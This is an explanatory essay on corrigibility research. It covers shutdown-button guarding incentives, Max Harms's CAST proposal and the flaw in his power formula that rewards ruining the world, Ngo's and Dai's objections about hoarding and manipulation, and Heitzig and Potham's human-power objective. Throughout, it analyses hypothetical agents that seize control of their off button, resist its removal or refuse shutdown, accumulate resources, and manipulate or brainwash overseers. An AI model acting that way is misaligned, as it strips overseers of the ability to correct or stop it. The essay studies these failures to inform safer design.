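The limit disappears if guards have no drawbacks, because every extra guard still lowers the probability of failure a little. It also disappears if the button has absolute priority. Even the smallest improvement then outweighs any drawback, so the agent keeps adding guards until it runs out of resources. Soares and colleagues ruled out preserving shutdown behaviour "at all costs" for this reason. A design that ranks correctability strictly above every other goal would have the same problem unless something else limited the guarding.

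The limit may be less firm than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, the example assumes very effective guards. If each one only halved the probability of failure, the agent with the bonus of 1,000 would buy eight instead of three. Second, guards would probably cost a more capable agent less. In the example, each tenfold drop in cost adds one guard, just as a tenfold rise in the bonus does.

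### When protecting the button does not lead to control

The simplest exception is an agent that only tolerates correction. It gets no reward for a working button, so it has no reason to buy guards. It still needs a reason not to break the button itself, which a penalty can provide. If breaking the button carries an extra penalty of 4, the agent expects 5 from breaking it and 6 from leaving it alone. The penalty doesn't apply to storm damage. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* suggests adding similar rules to the reward function to discourage actions that may damage the button's physical parts. In its simulations of an agent that makes cars, the agent is deterred from pressing or disabling the button when doing so reduces car production.

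With a fine alone, the button still fails half the time. The agent could help by reporting the damage and leaving the repair to people. To do this, it only has to notice the damage and send a message, which requires very little control. But reporting works only if people can respond in time.

Other exceptions apply even to an agent that values a working button. The table shows how many guards the agent would install in different versions of the example.

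| Change to the example | Guards, bonus of 20 | Guards, bonus of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3 |
| The agent earns the full bonus once the button has a 95% chance of working | 1 | 1 |
| The run lasts a day, where the original lasted a year | 0 | 1 |
| Each guard also carries a penalty of 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Guards are free, but each needs its own button, which works 99% of the time | 2 | 2 |
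| Guards are free | no limit | no limit |

**A threshold** of a 95 per cent chance that the button works makes the agent stop at one guard, however large the bonus. The threshold has to apply to the probability, because an agent that must be certain the button works can always check once more. A threshold doesn't forbid extra guards. Their cost rules them out in the example, but an agent that picked at random among the plans that reach 95 per cent might pick one with a thousand.

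If the agent has a short horizon, most guards on its button aren't worth the resources they use, because a button that fails with probability 0.5 over a year fails with a probability of only about 0.002 on a given day. This assumes that a guard uses the same resources however briefly the agent needs it. If the resources shrank in proportion to the time, the short horizon would make little difference. A short-sighted agent also has little reason to avoid damage that will only show up next year, and any successors it builds would have to be equally short-sighted.

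In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Turner described an experiment with attainable utility preservation, his method of penalising an agent for changing what it is able to do. The agent can reach its goal quickly by shoving a box into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path around the box. The penalty is based on randomly generated goals, in the hope that an agent that keeps many of them achievable will also happen to preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

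A fixed penalty reduces the number of guards, but a large enough bonus outweighs it, so designers would have to choose the sizes of both together. Turner's penalty might also discourage repairs. If a storm breaks the button and the agent does nothing, nobody can stop the agent from pursuing its goals. Repairing the button would let people stop the agent again, which changes how much it can expect to achieve, and the penalty could apply to that change.

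Protecting the button can get in the overseer's way. Suppose the agent keeps saboteurs out by locking three of the overseer's four doors. The button is safer, but the overseer has fewer options. An agent that valued those options as well as the button would lock fewer doors, or none. Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction sets a minimum standard by ruling out protection that leaves people worse off than if the system had shut down.

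An agent that guards its button can also make the button useless, for example by sealing it in a vault where nobody can press it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a related failure in an agent designed to have no direct incentive to prevent a press. The agent's other goals may still give it an indirect incentive to control the button. It has nothing to gain by trying if the overseers would always press the button before it could block their access. If it has a good chance of blocking them first, taking control of the button may be its best plan. A bonus for correctability should therefore depend on whether the overseer can use the button, not merely on whether the button is intact.

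The second-to-last row of the table applies if the guards are machines that people must also be able to stop. The agent then earns its bonus only if every button works. The probability of this is about 94 per cent with one guard, 97.5 per cent with two and 97 per cent with three, so adding a third guard lowers the agent's chance of earning the bonus, even though the guard is free. But a steel cover doesn't need a stop button, so this limit applies only to guards that act on their own.

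None of these changes deals with an overseer who wants to remove the button, perhaps to replace it with a better one. An agent that values this particular button would treat the overseer as another threat to the button. It would resist the removal to stay correctable, even though the removal is itself a correction.

### The power-seeking objection to Harms's definition

Harms informally defines a corrigible agent as one that cautiously thinks of itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its overseer to fix its flaws and mistakes. If someone asked for a cup of coffee, the agent would check what kind they want, make sure it won't spill or burn anyone, and then simply bring it.

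A reader objected that this agent might still seek power. It could notice that a larger supply of coffee makes a spill less of a risk, and start to accumulate coffee for that reason. It would still be corrigible in the sense that it would tell people exactly what it was doing and why. But if the agent makes millions of decisions and people can review only a few, some harmful ones will get through. People also can't train the agent to avoid a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

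Harms gave two replies. One was that the agent will put corrigibility ahead of fetching coffee when the two conflict, so it will fetch coffee only in ways that leave it equally corrigible. He compared this to a hungry person who decides to drive to a shop. The person gets into a car to make the trip, but nobody would say they are trying to get into cars as much as possible.

The other reply was that the agent works from something like a list of approved actions. It assumes by default that any action with large effects is bad, and the overseer gradually approves particular actions. Even if the agent were certain that the overseer wanted cancer cured, it would try to give the overseer the ability to cure it rather than set out to cure it itself. The reader accepted this and agreed that the trade-off with corrigibility was key.

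The comparison with driving works for coffee, because the agent wants coffee for the sake of a task. It doesn't help if the agent wants resources for the sake of corrigibility itself, because putting corrigibility first then strengthens its motive to acquire them. In a separate exchange, Harms doubted that an agent could ever be corrigible enough to have nothing left to do, because it could use any spare time, money, energy or computing power to make itself slightly more transparent, cautious or robust. He also expected that an agent that maximised only its own ability to be shut down would be deeply incorrigible, and would fight its developers when they tried to train other qualities into it.

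The list of approved actions is a better answer, but it depends on what the agent is trying to keep correctable. Building a fortress around the button helps if the agent aims only to protect the button. But if it aims to preserve people's ability to undo anything it does, building a fortress without permission makes it less correctable, because the fortress is a large change that is hard to reverse. Harms clearly means the broader aim. In one of his stories, Cora realises that Prince would have more attention for correcting her if he weren't distracted by the needs of the world's poor, and that a lot of money would help. She considers selling services, trading stocks and stealing, but rejects them all as too likely to have unintended consequences. Instead, she does research that Prince could use to become rich. When she tells him, he limits her to theoretical work on certain subjects.

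In this story, Cora is drawn towards acquiring resources, and only her caution restrains her. The stories describe how Harms wants such an agent to behave, but they are not evidence that training would produce one. His later attempt to express the idea as a formula had serious flaws.

Neither reply deals with the number of decisions people would have to review if they approved actions one by one. In another story, Prince complains that Cora bothers him with trivial matters, such as a candle she has blown out and a nail she has removed from the garage wall. An overseer who approves whole categories of action to save time gives up some of the protection that approval was meant to provide.

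### Kulveit's suggestions for limiting resource acquisition

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested restrictions that don't rely on the agent's caution, as part of a longer list of safeguards for an AI with one limited task. He proposes choosing distant parts of the environment, such as an asteroid or part of the Earth's core, and penalising the AI for mutual information between its state and theirs. If the AI mined the asteroid, anyone who knew the AI's state perfectly could easily predict the asteroid's, so the penalty would be high. Empowerment is also based on mutual information, but here the designers want to keep it low.

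This penalty would discourage an agent from stripping asteroids to build guards. It would not discourage guards next to the button, which may be an advantage, since people might want those. But mutual information is symmetric, so an agent that only studied the asteroid through a telescope would also be penalized. And an agent that was certain to mine the asteroid regardless of its own state would not be penalized, because its state would give no information about the result.

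A related suggestion is to penalise the AI heavily for disturbing certain distant places without telling it which ones. It would then have a reason to avoid large changes everywhere. Kulveit also suggests leaving the AI uncertain about its exact task, so that it has a reason to ask people questions.

His most unusual suggestion is to make the AI want to stop existing, and to make completing the task its easiest and safest way of doing so. Such an agent would have little use for resources that outlast the task. But if it found an easier way to stop existing, it would take it, which brings back the incentive to provoke a shutdown.

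## What goes wrong when an agent maximises human power?

Kulveit's safeguards restrain an agent that has a task of its own, whereas Max Harms proposes an agent whose only goal is corrigibility. In *0. CAST* (2024), which introduces a series of essays, he calls this approach "corrigibility as singular target", or CAST, and says that making corrigibility one of many desirable properties is likely a bad idea. An agent that wants to be correctable and also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist any correction that would delay the cure.

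An agent trained this way would still do useful work, because giving orders is one of the ways people correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* gives the example of an overseer telling an agent to draw cats. The pictures themselves don't affect anyone's power to correct the agent, but ignoring even one order would reduce the overseer's power over it. The agent therefore checks for harmful side effects and then draws the cats.

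The proposal therefore depends on what it means for the overseer to have power. Harms tried to define this with a formula, but the formula turned out to reward an agent for ruining the world.

### The formula for power

Harms starts from the idea that people have power when their values shape some part of the world through their actions. He writes this as

$$\text{power}(x)=\mathbb E_{\substack{v,\,v'\sim Q\\ a\sim P(A\mid x,v)\\ d\sim P(D\mid x,v',a)}}\big[v(d)\big]\;-\;\mathbb E_{\substack{v,\,v'\sim Q\\ a'\sim P(A\mid x,v')\\ d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',a')}}\big[v(d')\big]$$

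- *x* is the environment, which includes the AI and how it behaves.
- *v* is a set of values the human might have, written as a function that gives each outcome a number. *v′* is another set, drawn separately.
- *Q* is the probability distribution that both sets come from. It favours simple values and stays fixed whatever the actual human wants. If *Q* followed people's real values, the agent could raise its score by making those values more random.
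- *a* is the action a human with values *v* takes in environment *x*, and *a′* is the action a human with values *v′* takes.
- *d* and *d′* are the resulting outcomes in *D*, the part of the world in question, such as what someone eats.
- *P* stands for the best available beliefs about how the world works, which may be the AI's own.

In both halves of the formula, everything about the person except the action, including their face and posture, reflects the values *v′*. The person acts as someone with values *v* would in the first half, and as someone with values *v′* would in the second. Both halves score the outcome by *v*, so the difference shows how much better the outcome is, judged by *v*, when the action fits *v* instead of *v′*.

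This arrangement is meant to separate having power from merely getting what one wants. In Harms's example, Queen Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 5 per cent of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two dishes 15 per cent of the time. On average, her meal is worth 44.5 to her. If someone with random tastes placed the order, her meal would be worth 13.3 to her. Her power is the difference, about 31. It would rise to about 57 if her servants always brought what she ordered.

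Now suppose the servants ignore Alice's orders and read her favourite dish from her body language. She always gets pizza, but her power is 0 because her order makes no difference. Her power is also 0 if an agent makes everyone order pizza because it is easy to supply, since the orders then no longer depend on what anyone likes. Unlike the measure in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the formula accounts for whether people like the results of their choices, so an agent can't score highly just by scrambling orders.

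The example also shows why an agent with this goal might seek control over its environment. Alice has more power when her servants are more competent, so an agent that maximises her power has an incentive to get better at supplying anything she might order. In this example, her control over the world depends on the agent's control over its environment.

### Why the formula rewards ruin

Harms published the flaw in 2025, after coming across it while working on a toy problem. To see it, suppose that people's actions reveal exactly which values led to them, and that the agent is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. We can then describe the agent's behaviour by a rule *f* with two inputs, the values the agent detects in the person and the values the person's action expresses. The formula becomes

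$$\text{power}=\mathbb E_{v,\,v'\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of human, one who wants a red wall and one who wants a blue wall. Each values a wall of the right colour at 1 and a wall of the wrong colour at 0. The agent can also ruin everything, which both value at −10.

An obedient agent paints whatever colour the person asks for. A ruinous agent first compares the request with the values it detects. It obeys if they differ and ruins everything if they match. Each row of the table has probability 1/4.

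| Values that score the outcome (*v*) | Values the agent detects (*v′*) | Obedient agent | Ruinous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| red | blue | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| blue | red | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| blue | blue | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **5.5** |

In the line where *v* is red and *v′* is blue, the first half of the formula covers a person who likes blue but asks for red. The request doesn't match the person's values, so the ruinous agent paints the wall red, which is worth 1 under *v*. In the second half, the same person asks for blue. The request now matches their values, so the agent ruins everything, which is worth −10 under *v*. Subtracting −10 adds 10 to the score.

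Real people act on their own values, so someone who wants a red wall asks for one. The agent sees that the request matches what they want and doesn't obey, and everyone gets −10. It obeys only when someone asks for a colour they don't want, which happens mainly in the formula's hypothetical comparison.

The formula never penalises the agent for this. The ruin appears in both halves and cancels out when *v* and *v′* are the same, but it appears only in the subtracted half when they differ, so worse ruin means a higher score. If ruin were worth −1,000, the ruinous agent would score 500.5. Harms concludes that an agent maximising his formula would try to do whatever people with typical values would recoil from, possibly including torture. The agent could easily start by making itself incorrigible.

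The ruinous agent has to detect people's values separately from their requests, but hiding those values would not fix the formula. Suppose there is a shade of red that people who like red value at 1 and people who like blue value at −10, and a shade of blue with these values reversed. An agent that knows only the request can use these shades and also score 5.5. It satisfies the person who makes the request, but raises its score by choosing a shade that the other kind of person hates. Harms described a related problem in 2024, writing that one could raise the score by making worlds that suit one set of values as bad as possible according to others, and that this probably needed more thought.

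### Two repairs

The obvious repair is to drop the subtraction and keep only the first half:

$$\text{power}'=\mathbb E_{v,\,v'\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v))\,\big]$$

Another is to keep the subtraction but draw a third set of values, *v\**, for the agent to detect in the second half:

$$\text{power}^*=\mathbb E_{v,\,v',\,v^*\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v^*,v'))\,\big]$$

The request and the detected values then match only by chance in both halves, so the subtracted half no longer singles out the case real people are in. The table compares the scores in the wall example. Its last row adds an agent that ignores every request and paints a two-coloured wall, which both kinds of people value at 1.

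| Agent | Original formula | No subtraction | Third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins everything when request and values match | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Obeys, using shades that the other kind of person hates | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Ignores requests and paints a wall everyone likes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both repairs rank the obedient agent above the ruinous one in this example. But without the subtraction, the formula no longer measures power, because an agent that ignores everyone can get the highest score by giving them something they all like. Harms also worries that unclear requests could give an agent an incentive to accumulate power. An agent unsure of what someone means would act on whatever suits the most typical values. If most values are easier to satisfy with more money and influence, the agent may accumulate both until the person clarifies the request. It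 would still have a reason to give people a clear way to state their preferences.

He rejects the version with a third set of values because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and doesn't seem to capture what power means. The third line of the table supports his concern about the minus sign, since choosing shades that other people hate still scores 5.5. He also points out that real people's requests do reflect their values and that the agent will find this out, so designers could not assume that it can't see those values and would have to teach it to ignore them.

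Harms concluded that the formula was worth keeping only as a cautionary tale, and that the main lesson was not to trust his mathematics. None of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the problem, although few had examined it closely. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had checked it seriously.

In 2024 he warned that putting such a formula at the centre of training would be a grave mistake. He preferred to train an agent to imitate carefully chosen examples, because he trusted people to spot a subtle failure in a concrete situation more than he trusted an equation. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, which he co-wrote the following year, also recommends such examples, but it proposes using a formal corrigibility score as a reward in training as well. The wall example is a strong reason not to use such a reward until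 someone has a much better formula.

### What Harms still defends

Harms still thinks that CAST is basically right. He argues that an agent slightly wrong about human values might cause a catastrophe, while people might be able to correct an agent slightly less corrigible than intended. He also considers corrigibility much simpler than human values, so designers have less to convey to the agent. These claims are about the informal idea, so the formula's failure doesn't refute them. But it weakens the claim of simplicity, because the person who has worked most on the idea has not managed to formalise it correctly.

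Harms has become less confident about how to reach the target. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* suggests that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because a nearly corrigible agent would want to help its overseer find and remove its remaining flaws. People often picture this as a ball rolling into a basin. Harms now thinks this picture hides the possibility that an agent behaves almost corrigibly while its internal design is far from that of a fully corrigible agent. Closing that gap might require an almost entirely new system, and such a large change could make things worse.

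Harms also expects developers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before the agent is reliably corrigible. He compares the problem to an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can tinker until the noise stops, but has to run the engine to find out whether the fault is also gone. Running a superhuman AI to test whether it is safe could be irreversible. With a good theory of how minds work, developers would know what else to check, but Harms thinks they don't have one.

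Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, convinced Harms of much of this. In their discussion on the podcast Doom Debates, Gillen agrees that corrigibility is a good target, and says he would aim for it himself if people understood AI much better. But he doesn't think that finding the ways an agent isn't corrigible and patching them one by one works well as engineering. Harms says that nobody should try to build a superintelligence at all. If companies insist, he thinks corrigibility is probably the least stupid goal to train it towards, and estimates that this might leave them with five problems to solve instead of six.

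There is little evidence to settle the disagreement. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, and Harms was looking for collaborators to do some.

### Power that people never get to spend

An agent may also keep people from using the power it gives them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, points out that an AI maximising human POWER, Turner's measure of how much reward one can obtain from a state, would never let people use it. Suppose someone can choose one of three houses to live in permanently. Averaged over random preferences, their POWER is close to 3/4 before they choose and 1/2 afterwards, as in the three-place environment, so an AI maximising it would stop them from choosing.

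The figure of 3/4 assumes that the person is free to move into any of the houses. That assumption is false if the AI will always stop them, and Ngo says that, intuitively, people who can never spend their power don't have any. He suggests measuring how well people would achieve their goals, averaged over different goals they might have. By this measure, people who got no house whatever they wanted would have little power. An AI maximising this quantity would have to let people pursue their goals but also protect them from self-destructive choices, and the balance would depend on which goals the average includes.

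Ngo recognises that the "if" is hard to define. A world where people valued paperclips instead of love would seem bizarre to anyone who knows a little about evolution, so an AI might conclude that the case was hypothetical and behave accordingly. Treating the change as an intervention in a causal model also fails, because the best policy is then roughly to wait until someone's goals suddenly and inexplicably change, and work hard for the new goals. Like Harms's ruinous agent, this waiting AI can earn its score in imagined cases and treat real people differently.

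Harms's formula can also lead to hoarding when people make more than one choice. He considered adding up the overseer's power over many moments. Because the formula uses the fixed distribution *Q*, the agent must then allow for every want the overseer might have at each later moment, regardless of the evidence about what they will actually want. It may therefore refuse to use up resources that a later version of the overseer could ask for, or refuse to shut down, because that would deprive those later versions of a powerful servant.

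Harms suggested making the agent care mostly about the present, based on its best guess of the time. When ordered to shut down, the agent would then have to satisfy only the overseer giving the order. This removes much of the reason for hoarding, but Harms suspected that focusing entirely on the present might be too extreme, and left open how much weight the past and future should get.

### Controls that people can't operate

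In response to Ngo, a commenter imagines an AI that hands someone a control panel for the universe. The panel can bring about anything the person wants, but they aren't clever enough to operate it, and most of the buttons they are likely to press only produce more paperclips. Empowerment, when measured as channel capacity, doesn't account for whether the person knows how to use the panel. With 1,024 unlabelled buttons that lead to 1,024 different outcomes, they have 10 bits of empowerment whether or not they know which button does what.

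Ngo isn't very worried, because he thinks any sensible model of what people do must allow for their limited intelligence. Harms's formula does this, since it uses the action a person would actually take instead of the best one available. Someone who presses buttons at random, regardless of what they want, has a power of 0. An agent could raise that person's power by labelling the buttons, or by replacing the panel with something simpler.

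The same commenter raises a harder case, in which a superintelligent AI changes people so that they value only power. The AI never has to stop them from spending their power, because they no longer want to spend it. Ngo concedes that many concepts become fragile when applied to a superintelligence, but thinks that empowerment might hold up longer than corrigibility. However, a measure of empowerment must specify which changes to people's values are acceptable in order to rule out this case.

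### Keeping people's values as they would have been

Harms's formula for power doesn't discourage brainwashing. The distribution *Q* stays the same whatever happens to people's real values, so an agent gains nothing merely by changing them, but it loses nothing either. If changing someone's values made their actions more effective, the agent would do it. Harms therefore multiplied two quantities to get his score for corrigibility:

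$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times \text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

"Empowerment" here means how much the agent's policy *π* raises the overseer's expected power compared with *π₀*, the policy of doing nothing. The second factor compares the probability distributions of the overseer's values under the two policies. It is 1 if the distributions are the same and falls towards 0 as they become more different.

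Harms called this a bad choice but knew of no better one. It penalises an agent for changing someone's values by brainwashing, but also for changing them through a conversation about the history of philosophy.

Wei Dai, who has written about the alignment of AI for many years, objected that the rule also prevents an agent from defending people against manipulation by others. Suppose that a propagandist will probably convert the overseer, with probability 0.9 if the agent does nothing and 0.1 if it intervenes. One similarity measure that Harms suggests is

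$$\text{sim}=e^{-D},\qquad D=0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx1.76$$

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The similarity falls to about 0.17, so protecting the overseer is worthwhile only if it also makes empowerment nearly six times as large. Leaving the propagandist alone keeps the similarity at 1.

Harms agreed and said the problem was even worse. The agent couldn't let the overseer use its general-purpose tools, such as a fortress, for self-defence, and in the extreme it might manipulate the overseer on behalf of people who would otherwise have done the manipulating themselves. The baseline also gives strange results over long periods. People would presumably switch off an AI that did nothing and build another. If that other AI would have brainwashed them, the actual agent has a reason to produce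 the same result.

His partial answer is to compare values only over the next moment. He supposes that the agent has a tiny chance of freezing for a minute, and asks what the overseer would value if it did. One minute of inactivity would hardly change anyone's values, so the agent could build the fortress on request. This seems to answer Dai's example, but it creates the opposite risk, because changes too small to matter in any one minute can add up over a year.

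Dai's broader criticism was that an agent can't avoid manipulating people's values unless someone understands those values, and corrigibility had seemed attractive because it promised to spare designers from having to understand them. Harms accepted that the machine would need at least a rough understanding of human values, but he still saw an advantage in not having to specify them beforehand. He suggested training the agent on uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a narrow set of tasks, making it passive everywhere else, and relaxing the limits gradually.

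### Does manipulation have an exact definition?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, suspects that the search for a better baseline will fail. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he traces the difficulty to a mistaken picture of free choice:

1. People intuitively think of a person's will as something that causes actions but has no causes of its own.
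2. They judge manipulation by tracing an action back to a will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, the trail leads back to Bob's will. Empowerment similarly means that a person's own will gets what it wants, and corrigibility means that more of what happens traces back to the overseer's will.
3. In reality, wants have causes such as hunger, upbringing and conversation. The better one can predict someone, the less sense it makes to say that the trail stops at their will.
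4. A very capable AI will predict people well, and its concepts will follow how the world really works. A wish not to manipulate people will then restrain it less and less.

He adds that people who become good at influencing others tend to call this inspiration or advice. An AI might likewise change people's norms gradually while considering this helpful advice.

Byrnes considers several replacements for the intuitive idea. He likes the idea of an AI that gives people information without caring what they end up wanting. But he thinks people will need AI to explain important and unfamiliar ideas, and it can't do that well unless it cares whether they understand. One could instead identify agents by their ability to reach predictable ends by unpredictable means, but then a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips who pursues them cleverly would still count as an agent. A third option is to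 use what someone would conclude after unlimited reflection as the baseline, but Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to respect that, or whether such reflection has a definite result.

He currently guesses that none of these concepts has a definition precise enough to be useful for alignment. The first three steps of his argument describe a real problem, but the last is less secure, because not every account of manipulation needs an uncaused will. One commenter describes deception as saying false things that predictably lead someone to act on false beliefs. An AI could recognise that however well it predicted people. It is harder to judge cases where the AI says only true things but chooses them for their effect.

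Byrnes claimed that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that his rule allows the AI to tell him a shop is closed, because this changes his plan to go there but not what he ultimately cares about. The rule does not allow the AI to tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs in order to change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem, but said he had no good idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction. The distinction resolves the shop example, but the rule still counts against a conversation about philosophy that may change what someone ultimately cares about in a way they would welcome, a defect Harms had already admitted.

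John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave a reason to think that an exact definition of corrigibility exists. General intelligence seems to work by dividing problems into smaller ones. If each part of a mind could reach its own subgoal by taking over the other parts, the mind would never solve anything complicated. The parts must therefore have something like corrigibility towards each other, and Wentworth guesses that capable minds arrive at it in similar ways. He admits that the argument doesn't provide the definition.

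Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. In his example, someone in a hurry to dry a sweater for an evening out doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because they still have the larger aim of looking nice in mind. Wentworth answered that the part focused on drying would be more likely to take attention away from other aims, and that people do lose track of their larger aims in this way. Byrnes agreed, but said that people notice the failure later and learn from it. Even if Wentworth is right, his argument is about parts of one mind, which fail together if they undermine each other. An AI that manipulates its overseer may still achieve its goal, so the same pressure doesn't necessarily protect the overseer.

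Another suggestion in the discussion, which draws on work by the Alignment Research Center, is to have a person's various possible future selves judge an action, including those the action would not produce. For example, someone who saw an extremely persuasive advertisement for paperclips would be pleased to have seen it, but versions of that person who never saw it could learn that it leads to a world full of paperclips, and most of them would reject it. The AI would show the advertisement only if the possible future selves approved on the whole. The commenter who describes this proposal expects it to fail for very superintelligent minds if only future humans do the judging, and notes that someone would have to decide how much weight each future self gets.

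Byrnes had also criticised Jacob Cannell, who argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that many human values derive from a drive for empowerment. Supporters of aiming AI at human empowerment expect such an AI to empower itself first and humanity afterwards. Byrnes understood Cannell to suggest that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and could then extend the idea to people. He objected that an AI built to make paperclips has an obvious reason to keep that goal fixed, while people are still working out what they want.

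Cannell replied that the passage Byrnes criticised dealt only with technical details of defining empowerment. He expects powerful AI to seek its own empowerment, but thinks an AI that sought only this would be a dangerous sociopath. He also accepts that an AI maximising human empowerment might find manipulating people the best way to increase their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. The problem is worse if the AI must also remain correctable, because an overseer it has manipulated may never ask it to stop.

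## How do agents built to increase human power behave in tests?

Harms found the flaw in his formula by reasoning about it, before anyone had trained an agent on it. Other researchers have since trained agents to increase human power in small simulated worlds and in a code editor. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, who co-wrote *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* with Harms, have developed the most detailed version of this goal. They hope that an agent with this goal would accept correction without a separate rule requiring it.

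### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power as roughly the number of goals they could reach. A goal is a set of states that someone might want, such as all the states in which a wall is red. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal the person actually has. For every possible goal *g*, it estimates *V(g)*, the probability that the person would reach *g* if they wanted to. It then combines these estimates:

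$$W=\log_2 X,\qquad X=\sum_{g}V(g)^{\zeta}$$

*W* is the person's power in bits. The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more. Two goals that the person is sure to reach if they try give *X* = 2, while four goals that they can each reach with probability 1/2 give only *X* = 1. If someone can choose freely among *k* guaranteed outcomes, their power is log₂ *k*, the same as their empowerment.

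The two measures differ when people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's robot models a person as sometimes acting from habit and otherwise tending to choose better actions, though not always the best one. It also models people as planning for the worst the robot might do, except for anything it has promised not to do, so the robot has a reason to make promises.

Suppose a person wants either task A or task B, and the robot can do only one. In the table, a person with labelled buttons is assumed to press the wrong one 10 per cent of the time.

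| What the robot does | Chance of A, if wanted | Chance of B, if wanted | *X* | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A without asking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Offers two buttons but doesn't reveal what they do | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Labels the buttons and commits to obeying them | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.70 |

The robot therefore labels the buttons. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to, because empowerment would be 1 bit with or without the labels.

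Adding buttons increases the person's power only up to a point. If *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best button, the ideal number of buttons is (e^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1). With *β* = 3 and *ζ* = 2, this is about 19 buttons, which give the person 2.4 bits of power. With 1,024 buttons, their empowerment would be higher, but their power would fall to −1.4 bits because they would rarely press the right one.

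### Several people, and a robot that doesn't fully maximise

When there are several people, the robot's reward in each state is

$$U=-\Big(\sum_{h}X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

where *X_h* is the value of *X* for person *h*. The people with the least power contribute most to the sum, and a larger *ξ* gives them still more weight. Setting *η* above 1 makes the robot prefer to spread power evenly over time.

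Heitzig and Potham choose *ξ* = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum the robot tries to lower is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's choice raises that person's term to 1, which already equals the original sum, so nothing the robot gives the other person can make up for it. This protection fails with three people. If they have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5, and the robot can lower it by taking one person's choice away and giving the other two more than 2 bits each.

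The robot also maximises softly. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−*Q*) raised to the power −*β_r*, where *Q* is the total future reward it expects from that action and is always negative. With *β_r* = 5, a robot choosing between actions worth −1 and −2 picks the worse one about 3 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham expect any formula for power to leave something out, and worry that a full maximiser would push whatever is missing to an extreme. Soft maximising would not have fixed Harms's formula, which gave the highest score to ruining the world, because a soft maximiser still usually picks the action with the highest score. The new formula avoids this flaw because it doesn't subtract one case from another, and ruining the world only makes goals harder to reach.

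### What the 2026 version changes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the main idea but derive most of the formulas from axioms. For example, they require that adding an unreachable goal leaves a person's power unchanged, and that making one goal more reliable at the expense of a less reliable one increases it. They prove that these and several other axioms force individual power to have the form given above, with *ζ* greater than 1. The new equations for the power of one person and of everyone together are

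$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta},\qquad P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

*C_h(g)* replaces the probability *V(g)* with a discounted version, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. Designers can now replace the robot's built-in model of how people decide with their own. Another new parameter controls how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty about the future.

The proofs concern the shape of the formulas. They don't show that the axioms are right, and people still have to choose the parameters. One result shows that *ξ* protects a person's last binary choice from a trade that benefits *k* others, each starting with 1 bit, if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting it from a trade that benefits a million people would require *ξ* to be about 20.

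### A robot with a key

The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper, but the 2025 paper includes one simulation. It takes place on a small grid, where a locked door separates a person from some of the squares. Only the robot can pick up the key. The person wants to reach a particular square, but the robot doesn't know which one and treats every open square as a possible goal.

Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way to let the person through. The last step is the most interesting because a robot trained only to open doors might have stayed in the doorway. But the test was very small, with one simulated person, and the robot had no off button to protect or disable.

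### Would the robot obey and let people stop it?

The papers' conclusions about obedience and shutdown come from calculations on small models, not from trained robots. In one model, a person orders the robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The robot decides beforehand how many times to ask for confirmation. Asking catches mistakes but delays the result. For a patient person with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks twice under the 2025 formula but only once under the 2026 formula, which counts the delay more fully.

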